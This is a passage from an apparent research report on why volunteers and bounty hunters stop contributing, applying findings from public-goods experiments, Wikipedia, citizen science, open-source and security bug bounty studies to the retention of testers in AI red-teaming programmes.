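In the ordinary game, a player who resents free riders can respond only by giving less, which also hurts everyone who gave. After each round, Fehr and Gächter showed players what each member of their group had given and let them pay to reduce anyone's earnings. One penalty point cost 1 token and cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth, and ten points cost 30 tokens. The 112 students, in groups of four with 20 tokens each, played ten rounds with this option and ten without it.

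| Groups | Penalties possible | Average given, all rounds | Average given, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same members throughout | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New members each round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New members each round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Many players paid to punish others, though a self-interested player would never do so, least of all in a group about to break up. The further someone's giving fell below the group's average, the more they punished that person. In the fixed groups, players who were penalised after holding something back gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases. When the experimenters removed the option to punish, giving dropped at once. The usual decline therefore depends partly on whether the rules let cooperative players respond to free riders in some way other than giving less.

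Penalties reduced earnings at first. Groups with fixed members did not earn more with penalties than without them until the fourth round, and groups whose members changed each round did not until the last two. The players also had to stay and accept their penalties, while a volunteer tester who feels badly treated can leave. Organisers cannot penalise users who never signed up to test, and these users make up most of the free riders on AI testing. Penalties are more practical against conduct that an organiser can see, such as copying another tester's attack or submitting careless reports.

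### Larger groups

The theory in the earlier section left open whether larger groups should do worse at providing a shared good. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) separated the effect of group size from that of the return *a* that each person gets from a contribution, since the two often change together. They compared groups of four and ten, and found that the larger groups did worse if the return fell as the group grew, but that size made no significant difference if the return stayed the same.

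Because ten people is still a small group, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran games with groups of up to 100, using 1,908 students in 87 experiments. Most of these games lasted for weeks, with each round open for several days. Students logged on during each round to divide 50 tokens, and their earnings counted towards extra course credit.

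When *a* was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When *a* was 0.75, group size made no clear difference. In three further games, groups of 40 played for cash in a single session and gave even more, so the course credit and the slow pace did not cause the result.

Cooperation is worth more in a large group if the return, a, stays the same. When a is 0.30 and tokens are worth one cent, full cooperation earns each member 10 cents more a round than if nobody gave in a group of four, and $14.50 more in a group of 100. Giving is also less risky in the larger group. To break even, a person who gives ten tokens needs the others to give about eight each in a group of four, but only about a quarter of a token each in a group of 100.

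When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, the others again had to give about eight tokens each for someone who gave ten to break even, and giving decayed substantially. This explanation is incomplete, because cooperation was also worth more in large groups when the return was 0.75, yet those groups gave no more than small ones.

*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (2019) describes online games in which up to 1,000 people made a decision every day. They behaved much as people do in smaller groups.

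A safety fix resembles the games with a constant return, because users don't have to divide it between them. In the earlier example of ten users, a tester spent $30 of time to get $10 of benefit, a return of about 0.33. For most real users, the personal return on an hour's testing is probably far smaller, perhaps even below the 0.03 at which giving decayed. These experiments therefore give little reason to think that a product's popularity in itself discourages testing, or that ordinary users will test a product just to make it slightly safer.

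### Students who stopped logging on

The games that lasted for weeks also measured whether people came back, which a single laboratory session can't do. The computer recorded a student who missed a round as having given nothing. In groups of 100, 35 to 45 per cent of students missed each round from the sixth onwards. In groups of four with the low return of 0.30, the share reached 60 per cent. All the students had volunteered and could earn up to three points on their final course grade.

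The averages count these absentees as giving nothing. If 40 per cent of a group are absent and the group as a whole gives 35 per cent of its tokens, those who took part gave about 58 per cent of theirs. Average giving may therefore fall mainly because fewer people take part, while those who do remain fairly generous. Some absentees may have stayed away because they had decided to give nothing, so these records, like the log of a bounty programme, cannot fully separate free riding from forgetting or losing interest.

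Isaac and colleagues also ran longer games in groups of ten. In two games of 40 rounds, giving fell from 57.5 per cent of tokens to 6.8 per cent. In one game of 60 rounds, it fell from 51 per cent to 19.2 per cent. Giving declined more slowly in the longer game, so it seemed to depend on the number of rounds left as well as the number already played. This evidence comes from only three games, all with very experienced players. If the pattern holds more widely, volunteers might keep up their effort for longer in a programme without a closing date than in a short campaign.

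### Shared work, audiences and rivals

In the token games, everyone can see the total, but giving takes no work. Psychologists have studied group tasks that do take physical or mental effort. Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in a group than alone. In *Social Loafing* (1993), Karau and Williams combined 78 studies of tasks such as shouting, pulling a rope and thinking up ideas. People tried less hard in groups by 0.44 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect.

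The effect weakened or disappeared when someone could evaluate each person's work, when the task was meaningful to the people doing it, and when nobody else's work could replace theirs. Bug bounties only partly meet the first condition, because a report carries its author's name but in most programmes nobody sees the failed attempts that preceded it. They often fail the last condition, because hundreds of people may be looking for the same flaw. Organisers could make testers harder to replace by asking each one to cover a particular language or type of failure, which might increase effort as well as improve coverage.

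A larger group can also encourage people to contribute. In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied a natural experiment, the Chinese government's block of Wikipedia in mainland China in October 2005. Editors elsewhere could still write for the Chinese-language edition, but they had lost many of their readers and fellow editors. They cut their contributions by 42.8 per cent on average.

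Zhang and Zhu conclude that contributors enjoy social benefits that grow with the size of the group. If these editors had cared only about the total amount of content, they would have had a reason to write more once others stopped. *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia*, a blog post on the study, also supports this conclusion, reporting that editors with talk pages reduced their work more, as did those who lost collaborators to the block.

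A smaller audience may not be the only reason. Editors often correct or extend each other's work, so when many of them disappear, the rest have less to respond to. The study also covers a single event, and a government block may have demoralised people in ways that an ordinary fall in numbers would not. Still, the result matters for any programme that relies on a community, because the departure of some members may lead others to do less.

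*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed the records of 9,661 programming prize competitions on the platform TopCoder. The study was observational, so the researchers did not choose how many rivals each contestant faced. Contestants' scores tended to fall as the number of rivals rose, which the researchers took as a sign of reduced effort. But a larger field was also more likely to include someone with an exceptional solution.

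Which effect was larger depended on the problem. More rivals mainly reduced effort when it was fairly clear how to solve the problem. When it was uncertain which approach would work, more rivals improved the best result and discouraged individuals less. This finding supports Terwiesch and Xu's theoretical argument for open entry. However, like their model, it concerns the best single result, while a testing programme needs many different results.

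### Small payments and symbolic awards

Paying volunteers a little to keep them involved could make them contribute less. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 Israeli students a fixed fee to take a 50-question test and offered some of them an extra payment for each correct answer. Students offered no extra payment answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, worth less than three US cents, averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 for students offered one shekel and 34.1 for those offered three.

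In a second experiment, pairs of high-school students collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised a reward equal to 1 per cent of what they raised collected 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected 219. The researchers paid the rewards themselves, so the students had no reason to worry about taking money from the charity.

Economists call this crowding out, meaning that payment weakens a motivation people already had. A small payment may make people see a favour as a badly paid job. Higher pay produced better results than no pay on the test but not in the charity collection. Both experiments measured performance on one occasion, so they do not show whether small payments make people leave sooner.

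How these results apply to bounties depends on who the testers are. Volunteers who want to make AI safer might find a $10 reward for a week's work insulting, while people who joined to earn money have less unpaid motivation to lose. Bounties also differ from payment per answer because most attempts earn nothing. A tester who expected to be paid and then receives nothing for a duplicate report may feel worse than one who never expected money, but these experiments did not test that.

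The evidence on retention is better for recognition without money. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, ran a field experiment with about 4,000 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia who had recently contributed. Over several months, she gave some of them, chosen at random, a purely symbolic award that other editors could see. The award raised the share of newcomers who were still active in the following month by about 20 per cent, and some of the effect lasted for a year.

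The 20 per cent increase is relative, so if 35 newcomers in 100 would have stayed without the award, about 42 stay with it. That is a useful gain for almost no cost, but most newcomers still leave. Random assignment makes it much clearer than in the Wikipedia block that the award caused the difference. All the newcomers had already contributed, so the experiment doesn't show whether an award would affect people who sign up and never start. An AI testing programme could copy the design cheaply by publicly thanking a random half of its new testers and comparing how many in each half return.

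### Why the results on group size disagree

Some of these studies suggest that people do less in larger groups, and others suggest that they do the same or more. Much of the disagreement arises because "group size" means something different in each.

| Study | What became larger or smaller | What happened to each person's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and colleagues | More people shared the benefit, with the same return to each | Rose when the return was low, no clear change when it was high |
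| Karau and Williams | People worked with others instead of alone | Fell, especially when nobody could identify individual work |
| Zhang and Zhu | Readers and fellow editors disappeared | Fell |
| Boudreau and colleagues | More rivals competed for a prize | Fell, but less so on uncertain problems |

When an AI testing competition doubles in size, each tester has a bigger audience and more people to learn from, but a smaller chance of winning and a greater risk of duplicating someone else's work. The studies do not show which effects would be stronger. The answer probably differs between beginners who enjoy being around other testers and experts who come for the money.

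An organiser could separate the effects of community size and rivalry by randomly assigning testers to leagues of different sizes, each with its own prizes in proportion to its membership, while letting everyone use the same forum. Testers would then share one community, and only their number of direct rivals would differ. If those in small leagues kept testing for longer, rivalry would be a likely cause of decay. The organiser would need to watch for copying between leagues, which a shared forum makes easy.

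### How closely the tasks resemble adversarial testing

Giving a token takes a second, requires no skill and always adds the same amount to the pot. Adversarial testing, by contrast, involves long runs of failure. A tester can spend an evening on an attack, produce nothing usable and not know whether the system is secure or the idea was poor. People may well give up on such work for reasons that a token game cannot reproduce, including boredom, discouragement and, when the subject is violence or abuse, distress.

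Testers may also become much better at attacking a model after a month of practice, whereas players in a token game are no better at giving in round ten than in round one. Practice makes each further success easier and gives testers a reason to stay. But it also means the organiser loses more when a tester leaves, because a newcomer cannot immediately do the same work, and counts of active testers don't measure this loss.

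In most of the games, players also learned after every round exactly how much their group had given. Testers usually see only a leaderboard or a few published findings, and have to guess how hard everyone else is working. Since conditional cooperators respond to what they believe about others, a programme that publicises only its most prolific testers might make people think that everyone is working hard, or that their own small efforts are unnecessary. Results from the token games don't show which reaction an organiser should expect.

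The programming contests are the most similar to adversarial testing in skill and uncertainty, but their problems have solutions, and the contests end within hours. Wikipedia editors, like testers, can leave and return over months, but they can finish an improvement and see it after a few minutes of work. A tester may spend weeks finding a flaw and then learn that someone else reported it first.

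## Who keeps contributing to open-source software, Wikipedia and citizen science

Online volunteer projects run for years, whereas laboratory games end within hours or weeks. The projects keep a dated record of almost everything each contributor does, so researchers can follow people from their first visit to their last. These contributors sort images, write software or edit an encyclopedia. None of them attack AI models, but their records show how participation in an open project changes over time.

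### Most volunteers come once

Citizen science projects ask the public to help with research, often by sorting images that computers handle badly. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, analysed the first 180 days of all seven projects that the platform Zooniverse launched in 2010. Volunteers' tasks included looking for planets in measurements of starlight and copying entries from old ships' logbooks. The 100,386 participants gave 129,540 hours, or about 77 minutes each on average.

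On average, 73 per cent of a project's participants never returned for a second day, and these people did only 15 per cent of the work. The top tenth of contributors did 79 per cent of it, or about 34 times as much per person as the other nine tenths. They did more mainly because they kept coming back. They also took 14 per cent less time per item than the rest, though they were generally no faster on their first day.

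Economists measure this kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and close to 1 when one person does almost everything. The seven citizen science projects averaged 0.85. Sauermann and Franzoni cite values of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and at least 0.92 for Wikipedia. Contributions are therefore very unequal in all three activities, even though they demand very different amounts of skill and time. An AI testing programme should probably expect similar inequality, although these figures can't be used to predict how much of the work its top tenth of contributors will do.

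Even committed volunteers visited less often over time. Among the 4 per cent who took part on at least seven days, the average gap between visits grew from 5.2 days at the start to 8.3 days between the sixth and seventh visits.

Activity in the projects was highest soon after launch and then fell, partly because Zooniverse announces each new project to its existing members. People who joined in the first week made up 22 per cent of participants and contributed 33 per cent of the hours. Their effort dropped quickly, and later arrivals did not make up for it. Publicity temporarily increased activity, as when *Time* magazine wrote about the search for planets, and sometimes brought back old volunteers as well as attracting new ones.

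Contributions to the Zooniverse projects were concentrated early on, even though the thousandth image is no harder to sort than the first. Easy flaws running out is therefore only one explanation for an early rush of bug bounty reports. A burst of curiosity can also cause one, even if many easy flaws remain.

The pool of volunteers can also shrink. *Quantifying online citizen science* covers the accounts of more than 14 million participants over two decades. Participation grew rapidly in the early 2000s and has continued to grow in projects that record nature, but it has declined in online crowdsourcing. Most participants have a background in science, and men dominate most projects except those that record nature, so an open invitation doesn't necessarily attract a cross-section of the public.

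### Making short visits useful

If most people will come only once, organisers can try to get more from that visit. In *Designing for dabblers and deterring drop-outs in citizen science*, Eveleigh, Jennett and colleagues (2014) surveyed and interviewed volunteers who transcribed ships' logbooks for the Old Weather project. Those who contributed little described "dabbling" for short periods. The researchers recommend dividing the work into pieces that take little time to finish.

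*Storm Crowds* (Barbosu and Gans, 2017) studied a Zooniverse project that combined two tasks into one. Each volunteer made fewer contributions after the change, but anonymous volunteers made more complete ones, and these were of high quality. Dividing a task may therefore increase the number of contributions but leave more of the work half done.

In AI testing, a small task might be writing a prompt in one's own language or checking whether a known attack still works. A multi-step attack on an AI agent is harder to divide into small tasks, because each step depends on how the agent responded to the last.

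Another approach is to encourage people just before they leave. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2016) tested this on Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of galaxies, in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*. They trained a program to predict whether a volunteer would stop within five minutes, from data such as the length of earlier visits and the time spent on each image. They then randomly divided 3,377 users into groups. When the program predicted that they were about to leave, some users saw a message telling them how helpful they had been. Others saw the same message at random times, and a control group saw no message.

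Volunteers who received the message at a time chosen by the program made 19.6 per cent more classifications than those who received it at random times. The message had no significant effect when sent at random times, compared with no message. Two other messages, one about the community and one telling people not to worry about mistakes, had no clear effect even when the program chose the time.

Galaxy Zoo (2018) described this result as a significant increase in engagement, but the volunteers produced more by working faster, not by staying longer than the control group. They took about 26 seconds per image after the message, compared with 33.5 in the control group, with no measurable loss of quality. The study left out 33 unusually active users, so it doesn't show whether such a message would affect the people who do most of the work.

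Faster work might not help red teaming, where a good attack often requires thought. Segal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is more relevant to retention. Researchers sent volunteers motivational emails several days after they had stopped, and more of them returned. An AI testing programme could likewise email past testers when it opens a new model, if it has kept their addresses.

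### How few departures would stall a project

Anyone may read, change and share the code of open-source software. Many companies depend on it, and many of its authors are volunteers. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for two thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until 2014, when a serious bug called Heartbleed, which affected millions of sites, was discovered.

Software researchers describe this dependence with the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated it by identifying each file's main author, the developer with the most expertise on it, based on who created and changed the file. They then counted how many of the leading developers it takes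 to account for at least half the files. If one developer is the main author of 60 files out of 100, the truck factor is one. If five developers are each the main author of 20, it is three.

Among 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the truck factor was one in 57 per cent and two in another 25 per cent. In 315 projects, or 16 per cent, all the key developers counted in the truck factor left at some point. Of those projects, 128 (41 per cent) recovered because someone new took over, usually just one person and usually within a year. The other 59 per cent did not recover, although anyone could legally have continued the work.

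Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 people who had taken over open-source projects, and 53 per cent of those who explained their motives said they were using the software themselves. Friendly and active maintainers were the most common source of help. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the people who could grant it had gone.

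An organiser of AI testing could also calculate a truck factor, by counting the fewest testers who account for half of all valid findings. This is worth doing separately for each language and type of attack, since a programme with a high overall number might still depend on one person for all its tests of voice assistants. The calculation would measure how much the programme depends on a few testers, but not whether replacements are likely to appear.

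### Breaks and permanent departures

Activity records make it hard to tell when someone has left. To decide how long a silence should count as leaving, Avelino and colleagues looked at gaps between contributions by key developers who later came back. A three-month limit would have wrongly classed 62 per cent of these developers as gone at least once. A one-year limit would have misclassified 18 per cent, and a two-year limit 5 per cent.

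*Myth* (2024), a paper that questions whether losing core developers is critical, cites similar findings from a study of 18 open-source projects. Every core developer took at least one break, and 45 per cent stopped completely for a year or more. Developers who had abandoned a project had a 35 to 55 per cent chance of returning. A bounty organiser who counts everyone inactive for three months as lost may therefore greatly overstate participation decay. The right cutoff for AI testing could be shorter or longer, and an organiser could find it by applying the same method to the programme's own log.

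Established open-source contributors mostly say they leave because of changes in their own lives. For *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, Miller, Widder and colleagues (2019) wrote to 702 people who had been very active on GitHub for at least 18 months and then almost stopped. Of the 151 who gave valid answers, 37 had moved to a job that did not support open-source work, 25 had changed their role or project, 24 had lost interest, 23 had no time for personal reasons, and 16 mentioned a lack of peer support. Many gave more than one reason.

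People may give a polite reason for leaving, so the researchers also checked public CVs. They compared 103 contributors who had stopped with 103 who had continued. They estimated that starting or leaving a job or course of study in the past year multiplied the risk of stopping by about 2.5. More active contributors and those working on popular projects were less likely to stop. The study covers people who stopped suddenly, so it may not describe those who stop gradually.

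Some departures are therefore beyond an organiser's control. Paying testers more would not keep someone whose new employer forbids outside work. Occasional contributors may respond more to how a project treats them. Barcomb, Stol and Riehle surveyed more than 100 occasional open-source contributors and found that those who were satisfied and felt committed to the community were more inclined to stay. However, people who intend to stay may still leave, and satisfied contributors may be those whom the work already suits.

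### Newcomers whose work is rejected

An organiser has much more control over how it reviews people's first contributions. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia (those making at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had begun to treat them worse.

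The researchers and volunteer editors rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share of newcomers who seemed to be acting in good faith fell from 92 per cent in early 2005 to 80 per cent in early 2006, then stayed roughly level, so lower newcomer quality can't explain the losses that followed.

Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good-faith Wikipedia newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session tripled, from 6.1 to 18.2 per cent. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent. Good-faith newcomers whose edits were undone had about 40 per cent lower odds of staying than those whose edits were not, after the researchers adjusted for the year, the number of edits and other differences.

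These figures also suggest that undone first edits explain only part of the decline. If every newcomer with an undone edit had left in 2007, and everyone else had stayed at the 2006 rate of 25.6 per cent, about 21 per cent of newcomers would have remained. Only 11.7 per cent did. Deleted articles and later rejections could account for some of the difference. Halfaker and colleagues also found that retention declined over the years for reasons separate from rejection in the first session. Their evidence that rejection drove people away is good, but it does not show that rejection caused most of the decline.

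Experienced Wikipedia editors increasingly used software that let them undo an edit with a click. Among good-faith newcomers who had an edit undone, the share affected by these tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40 per cent by 2010. When newcomers went to an article's discussion page to talk about the rejection, editors who had used a fast reviewing program called Huggle replied 7 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in 2010 for those who had undone edits by hand. Rejection through a tool was also associated with a further drop in retention, though the estimate for good-faith newcomers was very imprecise.

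The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) summarises a study of 769 other large wikis, where newcomers also had more of their edits undone and stayed for less time as the sites aged. These wikis peaked in different years, so the spread of Facebook and smartphones is unlikely to have caused their decline. They had too few automated tools for the study to test the effect of that software. The University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* reports that new content on such sites typically starts to decline gradually after five to seven years. An ageing project may therefore lose contributors for reasons that better reviewing would not remove.

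Triage is the closest equivalent in AI testing. A newcomer who is told in one line that their first report is invalid is in much the same position as the Wikipedia editor who gets no reply. Automating triage to cope with machine-written reports would increase the risk of losing newcomers. Halfaker and colleagues suggest that reviewers can sometimes rewrite an imperfect contribution instead of rejecting it. Similarly, a triage team could ask for a missing detail before closing a report. Recognition may also help, since a symbolic award kept more new editors active in Gallus's experiment on the German-language Wikipedia.

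### How adversarial testing differs

A Galaxy Zoo volunteer classifies an image in about half a minute, and every answer is useful, even when the image contains nothing interesting. A red teamer's failed attempts usually go unused because most programmes provide no way to submit them. Organisers could make red teaming more like citizen science by accepting logs of failed attempts, which they also need to calculate an attack success rate.

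Citizen science projects can check simple answers by comparing them. If 38 of 40 people call a galaxy a spiral, the project can accept that answer without an expert looking at the image. This method fails for red teaming because one successful attack shows that a safeguard can be broken, even if 39 other people failed to break it. Someone has to repeat the attack to confirm that it works. A large influx of beginners therefore adds little checking work for a citizen science project but may add a lot for a red-teaming programme.

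Open-source contributors also benefit personally from their work in a way that most testers do not. A developer who fixes a program she uses at work can then use the fixed version. A tester who finds a way to extract dangerous biological instructions from a model gains little personally when the model's developer blocks it. Testers who build products on the model are an exception, because they need it to be reliable. They may resemble the users who rescued abandoned software, and organisers might do well to recruit them.

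These differences make it risky to apply the 73 per cent figure for one-day visitors to an AI testing programme. Frustration could push the figure higher. But a bounty that requires an application and a signed agreement will discourage casual visitors before they start, so fewer of those who begin may leave after a day. Prize money could also keep some people who would have abandoned unpaid work.

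### Whether turnover matters when newcomers keep arriving

The number of active people in a steady programme equals the number who join each week multiplied by the average number of weeks they stay. A programme that 50 people join each week for two weeks each has 100 active at any time, and so does one that 10 people join each week for ten weeks each. When the task takes no practice, the two programmes may get the same amount of work done. But if people need three weeks to become good at it, the first programme never has a skilled contributor, while the second has 70 at any time.

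Some citizen science tasks need almost no practice. The hydrology study *Citizen science* describes a Zooniverse project in which people judged how similar pairs of maps were. The project needed 43,800 classifications and got them in 64 days. After a rush in the first week, it gained about 40 new users and 650 classifications a day. The count of new users is too high because the site counted returning unregistered visitors as new. Still, the organisers needed a fixed number of simple judgements, and it made little difference to them who provided them.

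Newcomers replaced departing contributors less well in the seven projects that Sauermann and Franzoni studied, where total effort fell even though people kept joining. The researchers also point out that a project loses the benefits of learning if most people take part only once. This loss was small for image sorting, where practice made the top contributors only a little faster. It would probably be larger in red teaming, where practice matters more.

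New volunteers may also choose different tasks from the volunteers they replace. *Countering Underproduction of Peer Produced Goods* (2025) describes self-selected tasks as a defining feature of peer production, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's term for projects such as Wikipedia and Linux. If the only volunteer testing a tedious but important type of failure leaves, the organiser may attract ten newcomers who all prefer other work.

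In 2012, nearly all the core editors of Wikitravel, a travel guide that anyone could edit, left after a conflict with the company that owned it. They started Wikivoyage with a copy of the same articles. Most occasional contributors stayed with Wikitravel, so the split offers an unusual test of what happens when a project loses its most active members. In a master's thesis, *Core-Periphery Value Dynamics in Peer Production Community Systems*, Ross (2026) compared 7,465 articles that appeared on both sites.

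Before the split, articles grew by about 11 per cent a year, according to the thesis's statistical model. Afterwards, they grew by about 2 per cent a year on Wikitravel and about 9 per cent on Wikivoyage. Wikivoyage also added more of the standard tags that organise details of hotels, restaurants and sights. Ross had expected Wikitravel, which had more occasional contributors, to add more information and Wikivoyage, which had the stronger core, to organise it better, but Wikivoyage did better on both.

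The split changed more than the mix of editors. Wikivoyage had a non-profit host and no advertising, while Wikitravel's remaining contributors had just seen its owner in open conflict with its volunteers. Either difference could have affected how much people wrote. A comparison of only two sites also can't establish how much of the gap came from losing the core editors. Still, having many occasional contributors was not enough to keep Wikitravel growing at its earlier pace.

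Article length also cannot show whether an occasional editor added a fact that no core editor knew. In AI testing, the equivalent could be a one-time contributor's report in a language that none of the regular testers speak.

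## Records of security bug bounties

Records of bounties for flaws in ordinary software are a closer guide to AI red teaming than image sorting or encyclopedia editing, because bounty hunters compete with each other and often find nothing. HackerOne (2025), a platform that hosts bounties for other organisations, counted $81 million in payouts and about 84,900 valid reports in its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*. Research on these records concerns flaws in websites, apps and browsers, so its results may not fully apply to AI models.

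### Many people earn a single bounty

*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) identified 2,504 contributors by matching names by hand across the public acknowledgement pages of 82 programmes. About 60 per cent had earned only one bounty, and 67 per cent had contributed to only one programme. The most active fifth had earned 64 per cent of all bounties. Some programmes published only names, not the number of flaws each person had reported, so the true share of one-time contributors may be lower.

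Contributions on HackerOne were also very unequal. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson found that the 100 users with the highest reputation had made 40,690 of almost 72,000 submissions by early 2019. Five people had made nearly a tenth of all submissions.

These figures look less extreme than those from Zooniverse, where the top tenth of volunteers did 79 per cent of the work, but the two sources count participants differently. Zooniverse records include anyone who has sorted one image, while acknowledgement pages list only bounty hunters who have found a valid flaw. If three other people searched and found nothing for every contributor whom Hata and colleagues counted, the 500 most active contributors would be 5 per cent of participants instead of 20 per cent, and they would still have 64 per cent of the bounties.

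It is also hard to judge someone's persistence from a single bounty. The recipient may have noticed a flaw by chance and never looked for another, or may have searched every weekend for a year and found only one. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi (2018) found a large productivity gap between hackers on the platform Open Bug Bounty, and think it probably reflects differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools.

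### The rush after launch

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured front-loading in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, using the dates and amounts of rewards in 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined roughly according to this formula, in which t is the time since launch:

discoveries per week ∝ t^−0.4

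The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The rate in week 52 is 52^−0.4, or about 0.21, times the rate in week 1, so a programme that received 100 reports in its first week would receive about 21 a week after a year. The table compares this curve with the earlier example of depletion, in which a fixed group of testers finds a tenth of the remaining flaws each week.

| Week | Maillart and colleagues' curve | Finding a tenth of remaining flaws each week |
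|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 57 | 73 |
| 12 | 37 | 31 |
| 26 | 27 | 7 |
| 52 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 104 | 16 | Almost 0 |

Discoveries in the real programmes slowed faster at first but continued for much longer. We would expect this if some flaws are much harder to find than others, if developers keep adding code with new flaws, or if new researchers keep arriving. All three are probably true, and we can't tell from the reward dates how much each contributes.

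Maillart and colleagues write that the initial peak accounts for most discoveries, but their curve implies less front-loading than that. On the curve, about 18 per cent of the first year's discoveries come in the first four weeks, compared with 8 per cent at a steady rate. The curve describes the median programme, and individual programmes can be very different. Twitter's rate of discovery stayed almost constant, while that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

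Walshe and Simpson, who collected data on 212 HackerOne programmes, describe the rate of discovery as relatively constant after the initial burst. This is compatible with the curve, which falls only from 21 to 16 during the second year. However, in *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) found a substantial decline with age in HackerOne's own data from 2014 to 2020. The typical programme received only four valid reports a month, and programmes older than three quarters of the sample received about 2.6 fewer a month than programmes younger than three quarters of it, after adjusting for other differences.

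Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and Peng Liu studied HackerOne in 2015, and Grossklags presented the results to the US Federal Trade Commission. According to the FTC's *PrivacyCon Segment 4 Transcript* (2016), he suggested that the first spike in reports might come from flaws that researchers had stockpiled, or from a burst of new work when a programme opened. If researchers had stockpiled many of the flaws, the first week's count would exaggerate how much testing took place that week.

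Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found that most of the HackerOne programmes they tested for a trend received fewer reports over time. They took this as a sign that the companies' security was improving. The test used only the dates of reports, so it couldn't distinguish a safer website from one that researchers had stopped examining.

The researchers found the opposite trend, with reports rising, on Wooyun, a Chinese platform where hackers could report flaws in almost any organisation's website, even uninvited. Wooyun covered 70 times as many organisations as HackerOne's 99, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. Grossklags told the FTC that reports were probably rising because many of these organisations were unprepared to handle them. Another possible reason is that organisations did not have to open a programme on Wooyun, so there was no launch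 to attract an early rush of reports.

### More researchers and more bugs

Maillart and colleagues also compared the number of bugs found in each programme, B, with the number of researchers taking part, h:

B ∝ h^1.10

With an exponent of 1.10, a programme with twice as many researchers finds about 2.14 times as many bugs, or 7 per cent more per person. An exponent of 1 would leave the number per person unchanged. The increase per person seems to conflict with contest theory, in which each person puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows.

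The formula compares different programmes, so it does not show what happens when one programme recruits more people. A famous company with hundreds of websites attracts more researchers and has more bugs to find. Suppose a small company has 10 researchers who find 20 bugs, and a large one has 100 who find 250. These numbers fit the formula, but the small company couldn't expect to find 230 more bugs by recruiting 90 more people, because its one website may not contain that many.

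The data consist of rewards, so the number of researchers probably leaves out those who never earned one. Adding fifty people who search and find nothing would not change either side of the formula. An organiser therefore can't use it to estimate how many bugs to expect from each person who signs up.

Most researchers find only a few bugs in any one programme. The share of researchers with more than x bounties in a programme falls roughly as x^−1.63, so about a third as many people pass 20 bounties as pass 10. Maillart and colleagues argue that each researcher has particular skills and soon runs out of bugs those skills can find. They advise organisers to put resources into recruiting new researchers rather than trying harder to keep successful ones.

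If this is right, some turnover is good for a programme, and participation decay matters less as long as newcomers with different skills replace those who leave. But researchers may also leave for a programme with better prospects, even though they could still find bugs in the old one.

### Why a researcher might move to another programme

To estimate how a researcher's prospects change, Maillart and colleagues multiplied the chance of making a certain number of finds by the total reward for making them:

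expected payoff = chance of making a kth find × total reward for k finds

They calculated this first for finds within one programme and then for finds across all programmes.

| Where the researcher searches | Chance of a kth find | Total reward for k finds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme | ∝ k^−1.85 | ∝ k^1.40 | ∝ k^−0.45 |
| All programmes | ∝ k^−1.05 | ∝ k^1.24 | ∝ k^0.19 |

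Within one programme, ten finds bring in about 25 times as much money as one, because later finds tend to earn higher rewards. But a tenth find is about 71 times less likely than a first, so the expected payoff at the tenth find is about 35 per cent of that at the first. Across all programmes, ten finds bring in about 17 times as much as one, and a tenth is about 11 times less likely than a first, so the expected payoff is roughly 55 per cent higher at the tenth.

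Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers have good reason to spread their work over many programmes. However, switching could partly explain the low chance of further finds in one programme. Someone who leaves after two bounties doesn't make a third find there, even if it would have been easy. Maillart and colleagues also leave the effort of searching out of their formula, because they had no reliable data on it. A researcher's payoff could rise across programmes while their hourly earnings fall, if each later find takes much longer.

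Keeping researchers interested in one programme could be expensive. Total payments grew in proportion to the number of finds raised to the power 1.27, so a programme with ten times as many finds paid about 19 times as much. Maillart and colleagues question whether bounties can sustain such costs in the long term. Raising rewards quickly enough to offset the falling chance of another find would cost even more.

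### Whether new programmes draw reports from old ones

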